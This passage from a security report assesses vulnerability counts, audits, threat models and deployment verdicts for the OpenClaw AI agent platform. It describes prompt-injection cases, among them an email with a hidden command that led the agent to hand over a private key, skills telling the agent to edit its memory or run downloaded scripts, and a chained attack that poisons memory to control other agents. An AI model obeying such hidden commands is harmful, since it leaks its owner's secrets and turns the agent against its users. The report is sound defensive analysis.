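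Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared function for checking senders would have prevented all 13 advisories. That is probably right, provided the function accepted only permanent IDs. If it had also accepted names, every channel would have had the flaw, though one change would have fixed them all. The study does not break down the 84 channel advisories added after February, so it is unclear how many of the 119 involve the same mistake.

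Fort lists the Nextcloud flaw as High, but under a different advisory number than the study does. He uses the study's number for a flaw in another channel, Nostr. Either his list or the study must be wrong, so searching for the advisory by its description is more reliable than searching by number.

### 512 and 680 findings from scanners

*Don't get pinched*, a post by the antivirus company Kaspersky, reports that an audit in late January found 512 vulnerabilities, eight of them critical, but does not explain how the auditors worked. *Medium Article Audit*, an AI-assisted analysis of two early reviews, calls this the Argus audit and says automated scanners and AI produced it. According to the analysis, none of the eight critical findings could be exploited as described, because the audit matched suspicious patterns in the code without considering the protections around them.

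This claim also needs caution, because the same analysis rejects all eight critical findings in the other review, by Saad Khalid. Either both reviews were poor or the analysis was too lenient. A flaw that cannot be exploited as described might also be exploitable in another way, and OpenClaw's January code contained at least one path to a full takeover, the one Levin found. Even so, 512 should not be read as a count of confirmed flaws, since OpenClaw still had fewer advisories than that by mid-April, after two and a half months of intense work by many researchers.

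A later scan gives a better idea of how many such findings are false alarms. For *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) scanned OpenClaw with Agent Audit, a tool some of them helped develop. They cite version 2026.9.3, so the scan probably dates from September. It produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting classed 615 (90.4%) as likely false positives. Of the other 65, they list 31 as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review. If the sorting was right, between 4.6% and 9.6% of the 680 findings were real.

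The sorting may have put a real flaw among the 615, and "confirmed" may mean only that the tool was confident. Of the 65 remaining findings, 58 concern credentials, for example direct access to the Mac's password store. Nian and colleagues say these reflect OpenClaw's design as a personal assistant that works with such stores, so some operators would not count them as flaws either.

Most of the 615 findings concern the broad privileges of extensions. OpenClaw trusts installed plug-ins by design, so these findings do not describe programming errors. But the attackers on ClawHub relied on users' trust in plug-ins, so a finding can point to a real danger even if it isn't a bug. The same scan also found one skill that told the agent to edit its long-term memory file and another that contained a command to download a script and run it immediately. Either instruction could come from an honest author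 trying to save users time or from an attacker trying to take over the agent.

The main text of *Auditable Agents* also reports a total of 617 findings, but those come from six agent projects other than OpenClaw.

False alarms take up developers' time. OpenClaw reports that its team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in one month, and about 460 of them were appeals from skill authors whose work the automated check had wrongly flagged.

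Scanners can also miss real flaws. In February the security company Endor Labs reported six flaws in OpenClaw, including the one that let a tool call choose the gateway's address. It recommends tracing data from where it enters the program to where the program uses it, because a flaw in an agent platform often spans several files. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*, Endor Labs says that traditional scanners, designed for ordinary web applications, cannot identify problems in the path from a model's output to a tool. A low number of findings from such a scanner would therefore be weak evidence that an agent platform is safe.

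### What AISLE's AI system found

AISLE uses an AI system, which it describes as autonomous, to search for flaws. Over a couple of weeks, the system found the 15 flaws described in AISLE's advisories, which made up about a fifth of those public in mid-February. OpenClaw's developers had accepted all 15 as real, so they are much better evidence than 15 unconfirmed findings from a scanner.

The most serious flaw, with a score of 9.4, was in an extension that lets people phone the agent. The extension was supposed to accept calls only from approved numbers, but it treated a missing caller ID as a match, so anyone who withheld their number could speak to the agent and use its tools. Most of AISLE's other findings, including the Nextcloud flaw, also let someone bypass a check on who may use the agent or what it may run.

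Fort writes that the findings of his company, AISLE, "skew toward the top of the severity scale". Ten of the 15 (67%) were rated High or Critical, but in his own table the share for all other contributors is about 64%. AISLE found more flaws than anyone else, but they were not noticeably more serious.

Fort does not say how many reports the developers rejected or how many suspected flaws AISLE discarded before reporting, so his post gives no false-alarm rate to compare with the 90% from the Agent Audit scan. The advisories credit three AISLE researchers by name, so people had some part in the work.

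### The Trail of Bits audit

The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw as part of Patch the Planet, a program it runs with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in important open-source software. OpenClaw published a recap of the audit on its website. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that recap dated September 21, reports 24 confirmed flaws. By severity, 2 were High, 16 Medium, 6 Low and none Critical. The reviewers used OpenAI's Codex to help search the code, and Trail of Bits' experts then reviewed the results.

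The 24 flaws are spread over 27 private advisories. The summary does not explain the difference, though some advisories may be duplicates. The project fixed all "actionable" issues in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 (a long-term support release), but it may have set aside others it did not consider actionable.

According to ClawBeat, several kinds of mistake recurred:

- Permissions did not always carry over when a request passed through several steps. An agent might, for example, lose track of a restriction when it handed part of a task to another agent.
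- OpenClaw sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule written for one name could miss another.
- The platform checked one resource or action and then used a different one, as in the races that Cyera found.
- Long-running tasks could keep access that the owner had withdrawn. If an owner removes a colleague's access while the colleague's task is running, the platform has to check again before each new action.

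OpenAI supports OpenClaw, employs its founder, supplied the search tool and runs the program behind the audit. Trail of Bits is a separate company, but the published results come from OpenClaw itself. A full report from Trail of Bits would be stronger evidence.

The results also show how incomplete public counts can be. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 64 proposed code changes and 51 public issues across all the projects in the program by June 22. The company said these figures undercounted the work because several projects take security reports privately and had not yet released most of them. Anyone counting only OpenClaw's public advisories would have missed the 27 private ones until the project released them.

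The five reviews compare as follows:

| Review | Date in 2026 | Method | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus, in Kaspersky | Late January | Scanners and AI | Unconfirmed findings | 512, with 8 called critical |
| AISLE | By mid-February | AI system | Published advisories | 15, with 1 Critical |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | January 31 to April 15 | Sorting others' reports | Published advisories | 470 |
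| Nian and colleagues | Probably September | Automated scan | Findings before sorting | 680, with 31 confirmed |
| Trail of Bits, in ClawBeat | September | AI search and human review | Confirmed flaws | 24, with none Critical |

Adding these totals together would be wrong, because AISLE's 15 advisories are among the 470 and the others may overlap too.

### What threat models add

Two threat models of OpenClaw appeared in February. A threat model describes how an attacker could reach a goal, including by using features that work as intended, whereas a list of bugs covers mistakes already found in the code.

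MITRE mapped four incidents to ATLAS, its catalog of attack techniques against AI systems. One began with control pages that owners had left open to the internet. OpenClaw gave full access only to local connections, but Kaspersky explains that some owners had put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them on. If an owner misconfigured the proxy, every request appeared to come from the local machine, so the gateway treated strangers as the owner. A reviewer who read only OpenClaw's code could miss this problem, because it also depends on how each owner configures the proxy.

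MITRE and Kaspersky seem to describe the same research on exposed control pages, but they disagree on how much control the researcher gained. Kaspersky says the researcher got full system administrator rights, while MITRE says those rights applied only inside the container. By MITRE's account, the incident was a full takeover only if the container held everything the platform could reach.

MITRE also records whether researchers have only demonstrated a technique or attackers have used it. It lists most of the techniques as demonstrated, but lists malicious skills and the theft of data through an agent's tools as already used by attackers. It suggests protections for all but three of the techniques. It was still investigating protections for those three, which include escape from the sandbox.

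Some of the weaknesses MITRE lists are unlikely to appear as a single bug. For example, OpenClaw stored text from websites, users and skills in the same memory, without recording how far to trust each source or when to delete the text. Even if every function involved worked correctly, the agent would still be easy to mislead.

Ken Huang of DistributedApps.ai wrote the other threat model, *OpenClaw Threat Model* (2026), which the industry group Cloud Security Alliance published. It covers the platform in seven layers, from the language model to the registry of plug-ins, and lists 39 threats, 11 of them rated Critical. Two of the 39 are missing protections. OpenClaw had nothing to detect unusual behavior while an agent was running, and no regular program of safety tests. A scanner that looks for faulty code would not find either problem, because neither comes from a faulty line of code.

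Huang also describes an attack that crosses several layers. An intruder enters through an exposed gateway, changes stored conversations to mislead the model, and then uses the agent to control other agents. The example shows operators which protections have to work together, though Huang does not report testing the whole attack.

Huang's threat model is weaker where it assumes that a protection in the code works. He rates gateway token guessing as Medium, partly because failed attempts lead to limits and lockouts. Six days later, Oasis Security published ClawJacked, an attack that worked because the gateway did not limit password guesses from loopback. Huang also rates forged sender identities as only Medium, citing code that verifies senders, although AISLE had already listed the Nextcloud flaw as High. A threat model can suggest where to look for flaws, but the protections it cites still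 need to be tested.

CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* compares running an agent like OpenClaw to managing a privileged employee, and recommends regular audits of the agent's configuration and state. OpenClaw includes a command for auditing an installation, but Huang warns that its deeper checks can fail to reach the gateway without the operator noticing. An operator who sees no warnings should therefore confirm that the checks were completed.

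### Why few advisories concern hidden commands

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the model's context, where hidden commands take effect, but Huang rates hidden commands in chat messages as Critical. These findings are compatible because the number of advisories is a poor measure of this danger.

Four of the advisories described by Suwansathit and colleagues are about vulnerabilities that the developers could fix in the code. In these cases, OpenClaw had copied Slack channel data, log headers, the names of linked resources or file paths into the model's context.

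Most hidden commands do not need such an opening. Kaspersky describes a test in which Matvey Kukuy, the head of Archestra.AI, emailed a hidden command to a mailbox connected to OpenClaw. He then asked the agent to check the mail, and it handed over a private key from the computer. The agent was supposed to read the email, and it had permission to read the key. Checking an installation's version number does not reveal whether this attack would work on it.

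OpenClaw's own rules also keep the official vulnerability count low. According to Nian and colleagues, its security policy counts a hidden command as a vulnerability only if the attack also gets past one of the platform's security boundaries. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what developers have to patch, but it means a researcher could demonstrate a serious attack without raising the count.

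Each advisory also counts once, no matter how often attackers could use the flaw. A hidden command can arrive in any email or web page an agent reads, while many of the 121 gateway flaws required a particular setting or a login and were fixed by an upgrade.

### Bad software or close attention

A total of 470 advisories in eleven weeks could mean that OpenClaw was badly written, or that unusually many people were examining it. The dates favor the explanation based on attention:

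| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 to February 16 | 73 | 4.3 |
| February 17 to 28 | 150 | 12.5 |
| March 1 to April 15 | 247 | 5.4 |

The daily rate nearly tripled in the second half of February and then fell by more than half. Code quality is unlikely to have changed that much in two weeks. More likely, reports arrived in bursts and the developers sometimes published many at once.

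Close examination also finds flaws in well-made software. Fort says the same AI system found 12 CVEs in OpenSSL, an encryption library that experts have reviewed for decades. He does not say how long each search took, so the 12 are not directly comparable with the 15 in OpenClaw.

But the kinds of mistakes suggest that OpenClaw's early code handled trust poorly. Anyone could learn from Telegram's documentation, without an advanced tool, that users can change their usernames. The 13 advisories on names and the 77 on command rules also show that developers repeated an approach that had already failed. A well-run project can have one such flaw, but its developers should look for the same mistake elsewhere after the first report.

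Attention therefore explains much of the number and timing of the advisories, and poor early design explains much of the repetition among them. Counting causes instead of advisories would give a smaller total, since Suwansathit and colleagues trace all 77 command-rule advisories to one approach. Ranking platforms by their number of advisories would also be a mistake, because a platform with five may be safer than OpenClaw or may have had only a few people looking for flaws.

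### Whether the September result shows improvement

The drop from 512 findings to 24 is weak evidence that OpenClaw improved, because the 512 were unconfirmed and the 24 had passed human review. The Agent Audit scan, probably run around the time of the September announcement, produced 680 findings. Someone who compared only the two scans, with 512 and 680 findings, could conclude that OpenClaw had become worse since January.

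Finding no Critical flaws is also weak evidence. According to Fort's table, at most 3 of the first 73 advisories were Critical. If new flaws were still Critical at that rate, more than a third of random groups of 24 would contain no Critical flaws.

Almost two thirds of the credits in Fort's table are for High or Critical flaws, compared with 2 of the 24 in September. That difference is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from different raters, since scores for a single flaw in Claw Chain varied widely. Trail of Bits may also have examined different parts of the platform. Still, the difference is modest evidence that the developers have removed many of the simplest failures, such as accepting an anonymous caller.

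The causes of the remaining flaws are less encouraging. Trail of Bits was still finding cases where OpenClaw checked one thing and then used another, months after the developers had fixed several like them. The developers have also kept changing the code. Version 2026.9.3 was available by September 13, and any code added since the audit could contain new mistakes.

To measure improvement, one team would have to examine the January version and a current one with the same method and the same amount of time. None of the five reviews did this.

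## How the findings decide whether a platform goes into production

Governments and companies had to decide whether to allow OpenClaw while researchers were still finding its flaws. Most of their decisions depended more on what the agent could access than on how many flaws it had.

### Verdicts on OpenClaw

On March 10, 2026, China's national computer emergency response team warned that OpenClaw's default settings were "extremely fragile". According to China Daily (2026), the team cited the high privileges that users give the agent, several published medium- and high-risk flaws, and web pages with hidden commands that could make the agent reveal keys. It advised users to tighten network controls, check where their plug-ins came from and install patches, but did not call for a ban.

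Other Chinese authorities went further that week. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes notices sent to government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks. Some notices banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers, and on personal phones that use the company network. Others only required approval. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* therefore makes the limits sound more uniform than they were. According to Parashuraman's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), Bloomberg relied on unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

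By then OpenClaw's developers had already fixed Levin's flaw and ClawJacked, the two best-known attacks from a web page, but hidden commands remained a danger in every version. Bloomberg also mentions that Beijing worried about foreign access to Chinese data and about losing control of a powerful technology. Companies elsewhere may not share those worries. Meanwhile, several Chinese cities were offering subsidies to companies that build on OpenClaw. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that on March 22 the emergency response team and an industry association published safety guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. China restricted OpenClaw in its most sensitive offices and tried to make it safer elsewhere.

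Microsoft's security researchers had published stricter general advice in February. *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) recommends treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keeping it off ordinary personal and work computers. Microsoft advises companies that need to evaluate it to use a separate virtual machine or physical computer, create accounts just for the agent, give it no sensitive data, monitor it, and be ready to rebuild the machine. It adds that most organizations may be better off not using OpenClaw at all.

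This guidance argues that OpenClaw runs skills and reads text from strangers, using its owner's credentials for both. Its evidence from real attacks is the malware in public skill registries. It cites no CVEs, so a release that fixed every known bug would not have changed the verdict. Microsoft sells many of the monitoring tools it recommends, but its main advice, to isolate the agent, doesn't require any of them.

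Soon afterwards, in March, Microsoft began testing a similar product on its own staff, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft wants to make people addicted to Scout, its new AI assistant*. That month, Reworked reports, chief executive Satya Nadella told investors that people would see a release of OpenClaw inside Microsoft as "launching a virus". GeekWire reports that the internal product, ClawPilot, had more than 3,000 daily users by May 1, up from 100 a week earlier. GeekWire calls ClawPilot OpenClaw-based, but Microsoft calls the desktop app "inspired by OpenClaw", so the trial may have tested little of OpenClaw's own code.

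ClawPilot led to Scout, a work assistant that does contain OpenClaw code. Microsoft says it treats the container the agent runs in as untrusted and keeps the agent's identity, tokens and rules outside it. Every tool call and network connection passes through a layer Microsoft controls, and all software packages come from a signed collection. Customers can get Scout only as an experimental release, and their administrators have to configure device policies first.

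Scout is consistent with the February guidance, since Scout is also designed on the assumption that an attacker may control the agent. But Microsoft reports no test results for these controls, and the number of employees using ClawPilot shows that there is demand for it but doesn't show whether it is safe.

Singapore's authorities set conditions for using OpenClaw rather than banning it. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (May 28, 2026) acknowledges the productivity benefits and refers readers to a case study by IMDA, the country's regulator for media and digital technology. The case study, which draws on trials by companies including Grab and Tencent, warns that OpenClaw has few built-in controls and that users have to add their own. The security company Sophos takes a position closer to Microsoft's. *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI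 security* calls OpenClaw a research project that people can run safely only in a disposable sandbox without sensitive data.

These verdicts all predate OpenClaw 2.0. The Register reviewed it on August 31, a day after its release, and found that users still had to switch on the sandbox and that OpenClaw stored passwords and API keys unencrypted. It also found that the new session-sharing controls had no network or file-system boundary behind them. The reviewer, Brandon Vigliarolo, concluded that OpenClaw was easier to install than before but was not secure by default.

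OpenClaw's developers do not dispute these facts. OpenClaw's *Secret store and egress* confirms that the secrets are stored unencrypted in a database that only its owner's user account can open. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the developers also acknowledge that the session controls are not a security boundary.

Switching on OpenClaw's sandbox protects a user's keys more than adding encryption alone would. Encryption would protect a copied backup, but OpenClaw has to decrypt a secret to use it, so an attacker who took over the platform could probably decrypt it too. File permissions keep out other users of the machine but not an agent without a sandbox, because its commands normally run under the same account as OpenClaw. OpenClaw warned in documentation from May that an agent can use its file and shell tools to read any unencrypted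 credential within its reach.

### The trusted operator

The developers defend many of these choices by saying that they designed each OpenClaw gateway for one operator, or for one team whose members trust one another (*Security trust model*). OpenClaw trusts anyone who has signed in to the gateway as an operator and anyone who can edit its settings files. Everyone who can message an agent shares that agent's permissions. By default, an agent without a sandbox can read the conversations of every other agent on the gateway. The developers tell people who do not trust one another to run separate gateways, preferably on separate machines.

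Under this policy, they close reports of hidden commands that bypass no other protection. That would probably include Zenity's document, since the agent was allowed to change its own settings.

The policy also covers commands on the host. In the default setup for a single operator, the agent can run any command without asking, which the developers say is intentional, for the user's convenience. In January OpenClaw still asked before running dangerous commands, so Levin's script had to turn the prompts off. With the new default, an attacker who misleads the agent no longer has to do that.

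In November, OpenClaw's *Security* nevertheless described the defaults as conservative. The gateway listens on loopback, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent. Group chats must be on an approved list. The exceptions it names are OpenClaw's container images, which accept connections from outside the container, and a few workplace channels, which trust every member of the workspace.

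These defaults tightly restrict who can contact the agent but place few limits on what it can do. They suit an agent that reads only its owner's messages, but not one that also reads email and web pages, where an attacker can hide commands without contacting the gateway. OpenClaw's developers advise operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage in advance. But the sandbox is off and commands are unrestricted by default, so most of that work is left to the operator.

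The sandbox is useful once it is on. According to documentation from July, OpenClaw then runs tools in a container that by default has no access to the network or the agent's real workspace. OpenClaw also blocks the container from some folders where developers keep keys, such as those for SSH and Amazon's cloud. The list that Suwansathit and colleagues quoted did not include these folders.

However, the shortest example in that documentation may protect less than a user expects, because it puts group chats in the sandbox but leaves the agent's main conversation on the host. If the owner asks the agent in that conversation to summarize a web page containing hidden commands, no sandbox separates those commands from the owner's files. The "all" setting sandboxes every conversation.

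OpenClaw can also keep secrets from the programs an agent starts. Each program receives a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real key only in requests to an approved destination. According to OpenClaw, users have to enable this, an agent can still misuse a service it is allowed to use, and such a service could send the key back.

GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), an advisory from July 2, confirms that OpenClaw still fully trusts installed plug-ins. It describes a flaw that let the model choose a local address, to which OpenClaw then sent the gateway's credentials. In February, the developers had fixed a similar flaw in tool calls.

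### What a CVSS score leaves out

A simple rule, such as rejecting any platform that has an unpatched flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 or more, can miss serious flaws. That rule would have allowed an OpenClaw installation vulnerable to Levin's attack, which scores 8.8 and gives the attacker control of the whole machine.

One problem is that the base score ignores what a particular agent can access. Users can adjust for this by rating how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter in their installation. In version 3.1, the formula multiplies each impact by 0.5 for Low, 1 for Medium or 1.5 for High. But it also caps the combined impact at 0.915, which a full takeover practically reaches without any adjustment. For Levin's flaw, this gives:

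| Installation | Importance of all three | Combined impact | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test machine with nothing of value | Low | 0.627 | 6.9 |
| No adjustment | Medium | 0.915 | 8.8 |
| Server with customer data | High | 0.915 (capped) | 8.8 |

The score falls if an installation is harmless but cannot rise if it is dangerous, so an agent with access to a million customer records gets the same 8.8 as an agent nobody has assessed.

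Scores also usually cover one flaw each. FIRST allows analysts to score several flaws as one combined attack, but an entry in a vulnerability database normally covers only one flaw. GitHub's ratings for the Claw Chain flaws therefore did not reflect what an attacker could do by combining them.

Design weaknesses, such as an agent's tendency to follow hidden commands, often have no score. Microsoft's guidance is based entirely on such weaknesses.

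CVSS 4.0 has an optional rating for whether a system recovers by itself, needs someone's help or cannot recover, but this rating does not change the score. It covers restoring service but not removing false memories that remain after a patch, as they can in Ruflo.

A high severity score is still a good reason to install a patch quickly, but an agent shouldn't go into production just because the score is low or missing.

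### OWASP's list and scoring scheme

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, tried to cover some of what CVSS omits by publishing a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list includes attackers redirecting an agent's goals, misuse of tools and permissions, compromised plug-ins, unexpected code execution and poisoned memory.

Most of the 2026 cases match an entry on the list. GitLost redirected an agent's goal, the ClawHub campaign used malicious plug-ins, and an attacker on Ruflo's bridge could poison memory. A reviewer can therefore use the list to name weaknesses that have no CVE and to justify asking a supplier about them. The list does not estimate how likely each weakness is or how much protection is enough.

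OWASP contributors have also drafted a scoring scheme, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.5 combines a flaw's CVSS score with a score for the agent that has the flaw:

```
Agent score = sum of ten traits, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1
AIVSS score = (CVSS base score + agent score) / 2 × threat factor
```

The traits include how independently the agent acts, which tools it uses, whether it has memory and whether it can change itself. The threat factor is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw and slightly lower otherwise.

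Suppose two agents have a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.8, and the threat factor is 1. An assistant with a shell, long-term memory and little supervision might have an agent score of 8, which gives an AIVSS score of 8.4. A narrow agent with an agent score of 3 would get 5.9. AIVSS distinguishes the two agents, which the CVSS base score cannot do. But because it averages the CVSS and agent scores, it also rates the powerful assistant lower than CVSS does. A company that blocks software scoring 8.5 or higher under CVSS would let this assistant through if it kept the same threshold for AIVSS.

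AIVSS has had little public testing. There seem to be no available results on whether separate teams give the same agent similar scores, or whether flaws with higher scores lead to more damage in real attacks. OWASP's agent list is more useful for choosing what to review than AIVSS is for deciding whether a platform passes.

### Seven questions for a decision

Someone deciding whether to use an agent platform needs answers to seven questions. For each question, some failures should rule the platform out, while the operator can offset others by adding a safeguard.

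| Question | Failure that should block use | Lesser failure and what offsets it |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the platform? | Strangers can sign in or give orders | It is visible on the internet: put it on a private network and require a long random token |
| What can it touch? | Data or accounts whose loss the owner could not accept | It has more rights than it needs: give it separate accounts with fewer |
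| Which protections are on by default? | An essential protection is missing, or the agent can turn it off | A protection is off: switch it on and test it |
| Who vets plug-ins? | The agent or any user can install one from an open registry | The registry's checks miss things: allow only reviewed plug-ins in fixed versions |
| How fast do fixes arrive? | A known takeover flaw has neither a fix nor a workaround | Upgrades are manual: assign someone to install them, and cut off access until they do |
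| Can someone trace its actions? | The only records are where an attacker could edit them | Logs are local: copy them to another machine as they are written |
| Can the owner undo a compromise? | There is no clean copy to rebuild from, or nobody knows which keys to cancel | Memory may contain false entries: restore a trusted copy or delete it |

The distinction depends mostly on whether something outside the agent's control can enforce the missing protection. A firewall on another device keeps working after an attacker takes over the agent, but the attacker can change any approval setting that the agent can edit. Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because six good answers do not make up for letting strangers give the agent orders.

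How quickly an operator needs fixes depends on who can reach the platform. Attackers reached Sysdig's Langflow decoys within 20 hours of the advisory, so a monthly update schedule is too slow for a server on the open internet. Even a fix released quickly, such as the one for ClawJacked, helps only once the operator installs it.

OpenClaw's records are useful but incomplete. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, the platform keeps transcripts of conversations and always tries to remove secrets from them. The transcripts can still contain private files and messages, and anyone with access to the folder where they are stored can read them. An attacker with full control of the platform could presumably change them too. Help Net Security reports that version 2.0 has an incognito mode, off by default, which replaces the normal transcript with a record that omits the conversation's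 content. A company that needs to reconstruct incidents should not allow this mode.

Some damage, such as the theft of a customer list, cannot be undone, even if the owner can rebuild the machine within hours. If such a loss would be unacceptable, the agent should not have access to the data.

### OpenClaw 2.0 in three settings

The verdicts below are this report's own. They apply to OpenClaw 2.0, released as version 2026.8.1, with later security fixes installed. They take into account documentation up to November 25, 2026.

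| Question | Personal laptop, default settings | Isolated machine, limited accounts | Company system with customer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach it? | The owner, and strangers through what it reads | The same | Staff, and customers through what it reads |
| What can it touch? | The owner's files and logged-in accounts | Accounts and data meant for the agent | Customer records |
| Which protections are on? | Loopback and sender checks | The same, plus separation from other machines | No firm boundary between users |
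| Who vets plug-ins? | ClawHub and the owner | ClawHub and the owner | The company, if it blocks other sources |
| How fast do fixes arrive? | When the owner upgrades | When the owner upgrades | When staff upgrade each gateway |
| Can someone trace its actions? | Only through local records | Yes, if the owner copies them elsewhere | Yes, if the company copies them elsewhere |
| Can the owner undo a compromise? | Only by cancelling every key and cleaning the laptop | Mostly, by rebuilding | Not if someone steals the records |
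| Verdict | Do not use | Use with conditions | Do not use |

OpenClaw 2.0 should not run with its default settings on a personal laptop. The agent can run commands as the owner without asking and without a sandbox. If it obeys even one command hidden in an email, it could expose saved passwords, work files and the keys in OpenClaw's own database. The loopback default does not prevent this, because the agent fetches the email itself.

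Many people have presumably used OpenClaw on a laptop without trouble, and nobody has measured how often such attacks happen. Someone with nothing valuable on the machine could reasonably accept the risk, but most people's laptops hold the accounts they would least like to lose. One of OpenClaw's maintainers, known as Shadow, warned that the project is too dangerous for anyone who doesn't understand how to run a command line.

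A skilled user can improve on the defaults by setting the sandbox to "all", requiring approval for commands outside it, and not connecting their main email account. These changes remove the clearest reason to block use, but the gateway and any plug-ins still run on the laptop, so a second machine is safer.

OpenClaw 2.0 is acceptable on an isolated machine with limited accounts, for work that would do the owner little harm if it were exposed or done wrongly. The machine can be an old computer or a virtual machine that holds no other work. The agent should have its own email address and keys with low spending limits. The owner should still turn on the sandbox, because it protects the gateway and its stored keys from the agent's tools.

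The owner also has to check the network settings, especially with OpenClaw's container images. Someone might choose a container for its isolation and not realize that the gateway now accepts connections from outside the container. A firewall and a long random token solve this. The machine should also be on a separate network, so that an attacker who takes over the agent cannot reach the owner's other devices.

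Microsoft recommends backing up the agent's workspace, which does not include credentials, so that the owner can rebuild quickly. But the workspace can contain memory and standing instructions, so the owner should keep at least one copy from before the agent first read outside text.

With these measures, the owner loses some time in a takeover, along with the agent's own accounts and whatever it was working on. The attacker can still harm others, for example by using the agent's mailbox to send convincing messages to the owner's contacts. The Trail of Bits audit gives this verdict some support because it found no Critical flaws. It does not change the verdict on the laptop, where the main problem is the permissive defaults.

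OpenClaw 2.0 should not go into production on a company system with customer data. Its developers designed each gateway for people who trust one another, but customers are strangers to the company and to each other. Customers who can message the agent share its permissions. Even if only staff can message it, any customer email it reads can contain a hidden command. If the agent can also search customer records and send replies, such a command could make it leak those records.

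Named roles for staff do not solve this, because the developers describe them as guardrails for collaboration, not isolation. The developers do accept one kind of shared company agent, which serves a single team whose members trust one another, does only business tasks, and runs on its own machine with its own accounts. If it has no customer data, that setup resembles the isolated machine and can be acceptable under the same conditions.

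A company could also build its own protections around OpenClaw. It would need a separate gateway for each group of people who do not trust one another, keys stored where the agent cannot read them, and a check outside the agent on every request for customer records. The agent should see only the record for the current case, so that one hidden command cannot expose the whole database. Scout's design has some of these features, but Microsoft offers it only as an experiment. The company should have an independent tester attack its system before it handles real customer data.

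Later releases could change these verdicts. The verdict on the laptop would improve if OpenClaw turned on the sandbox for every conversation and required approval for commands outside it. Encrypting the secret store would not be enough. OpenClaw's November overview of conservative defaults still did not include the sandbox. For customer data, OpenClaw would also need boundaries between users that the operating system and the network enforce. An existing installation may keep its old settings after an upgrade, so operators should check them each time.

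### The duty to report exploited flaws in the EU

An operator can act on a flaw only after learning about it. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their products to a national incident response team and to ENISA. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

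The reporting duty covers software already on the EU market, while most of the Act's other requirements apply only from December 11, 2027. A company must report a flaw once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on someone's system without permission. Research demonstrations such as AutoJack and Claw Chain do not meet that test by themselves. It is less clear how authorities would treat a hidden command that exploits no bug. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so a company could not rely on OpenClaw's narrower policy to decide what it must report.

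The Act applies to whoever supplies a product commercially under their own name, even if the product is free. A company that sells an OpenClaw-based assistant in the EU would therefore have to report an exploited flaw in the assistant, including one in OpenClaw's own code. A company that only uses OpenClaw internally doesn't have this duty under the Act, though other laws may require it to report a breach.

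The Act exempts volunteers who publish open-source code without any commercial activity. It places lighter obligations on open-source stewards, which are organizations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. A steward must report exploited flaws to the extent that it takes part in developing the software, but authorities cannot fine it for failing to do so. The OpenClaw Foundation appears to be a steward, although that depends on its exact role.

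Reports under the Act are not automatically public, so operators can't count on it for a complete list of exploited flaws. Before choosing a platform, a company in the EU can ask which organization accepts the manufacturer's duties and how that organization will contact users. If none does, the company has to watch for advisories and reports of attacks itself.
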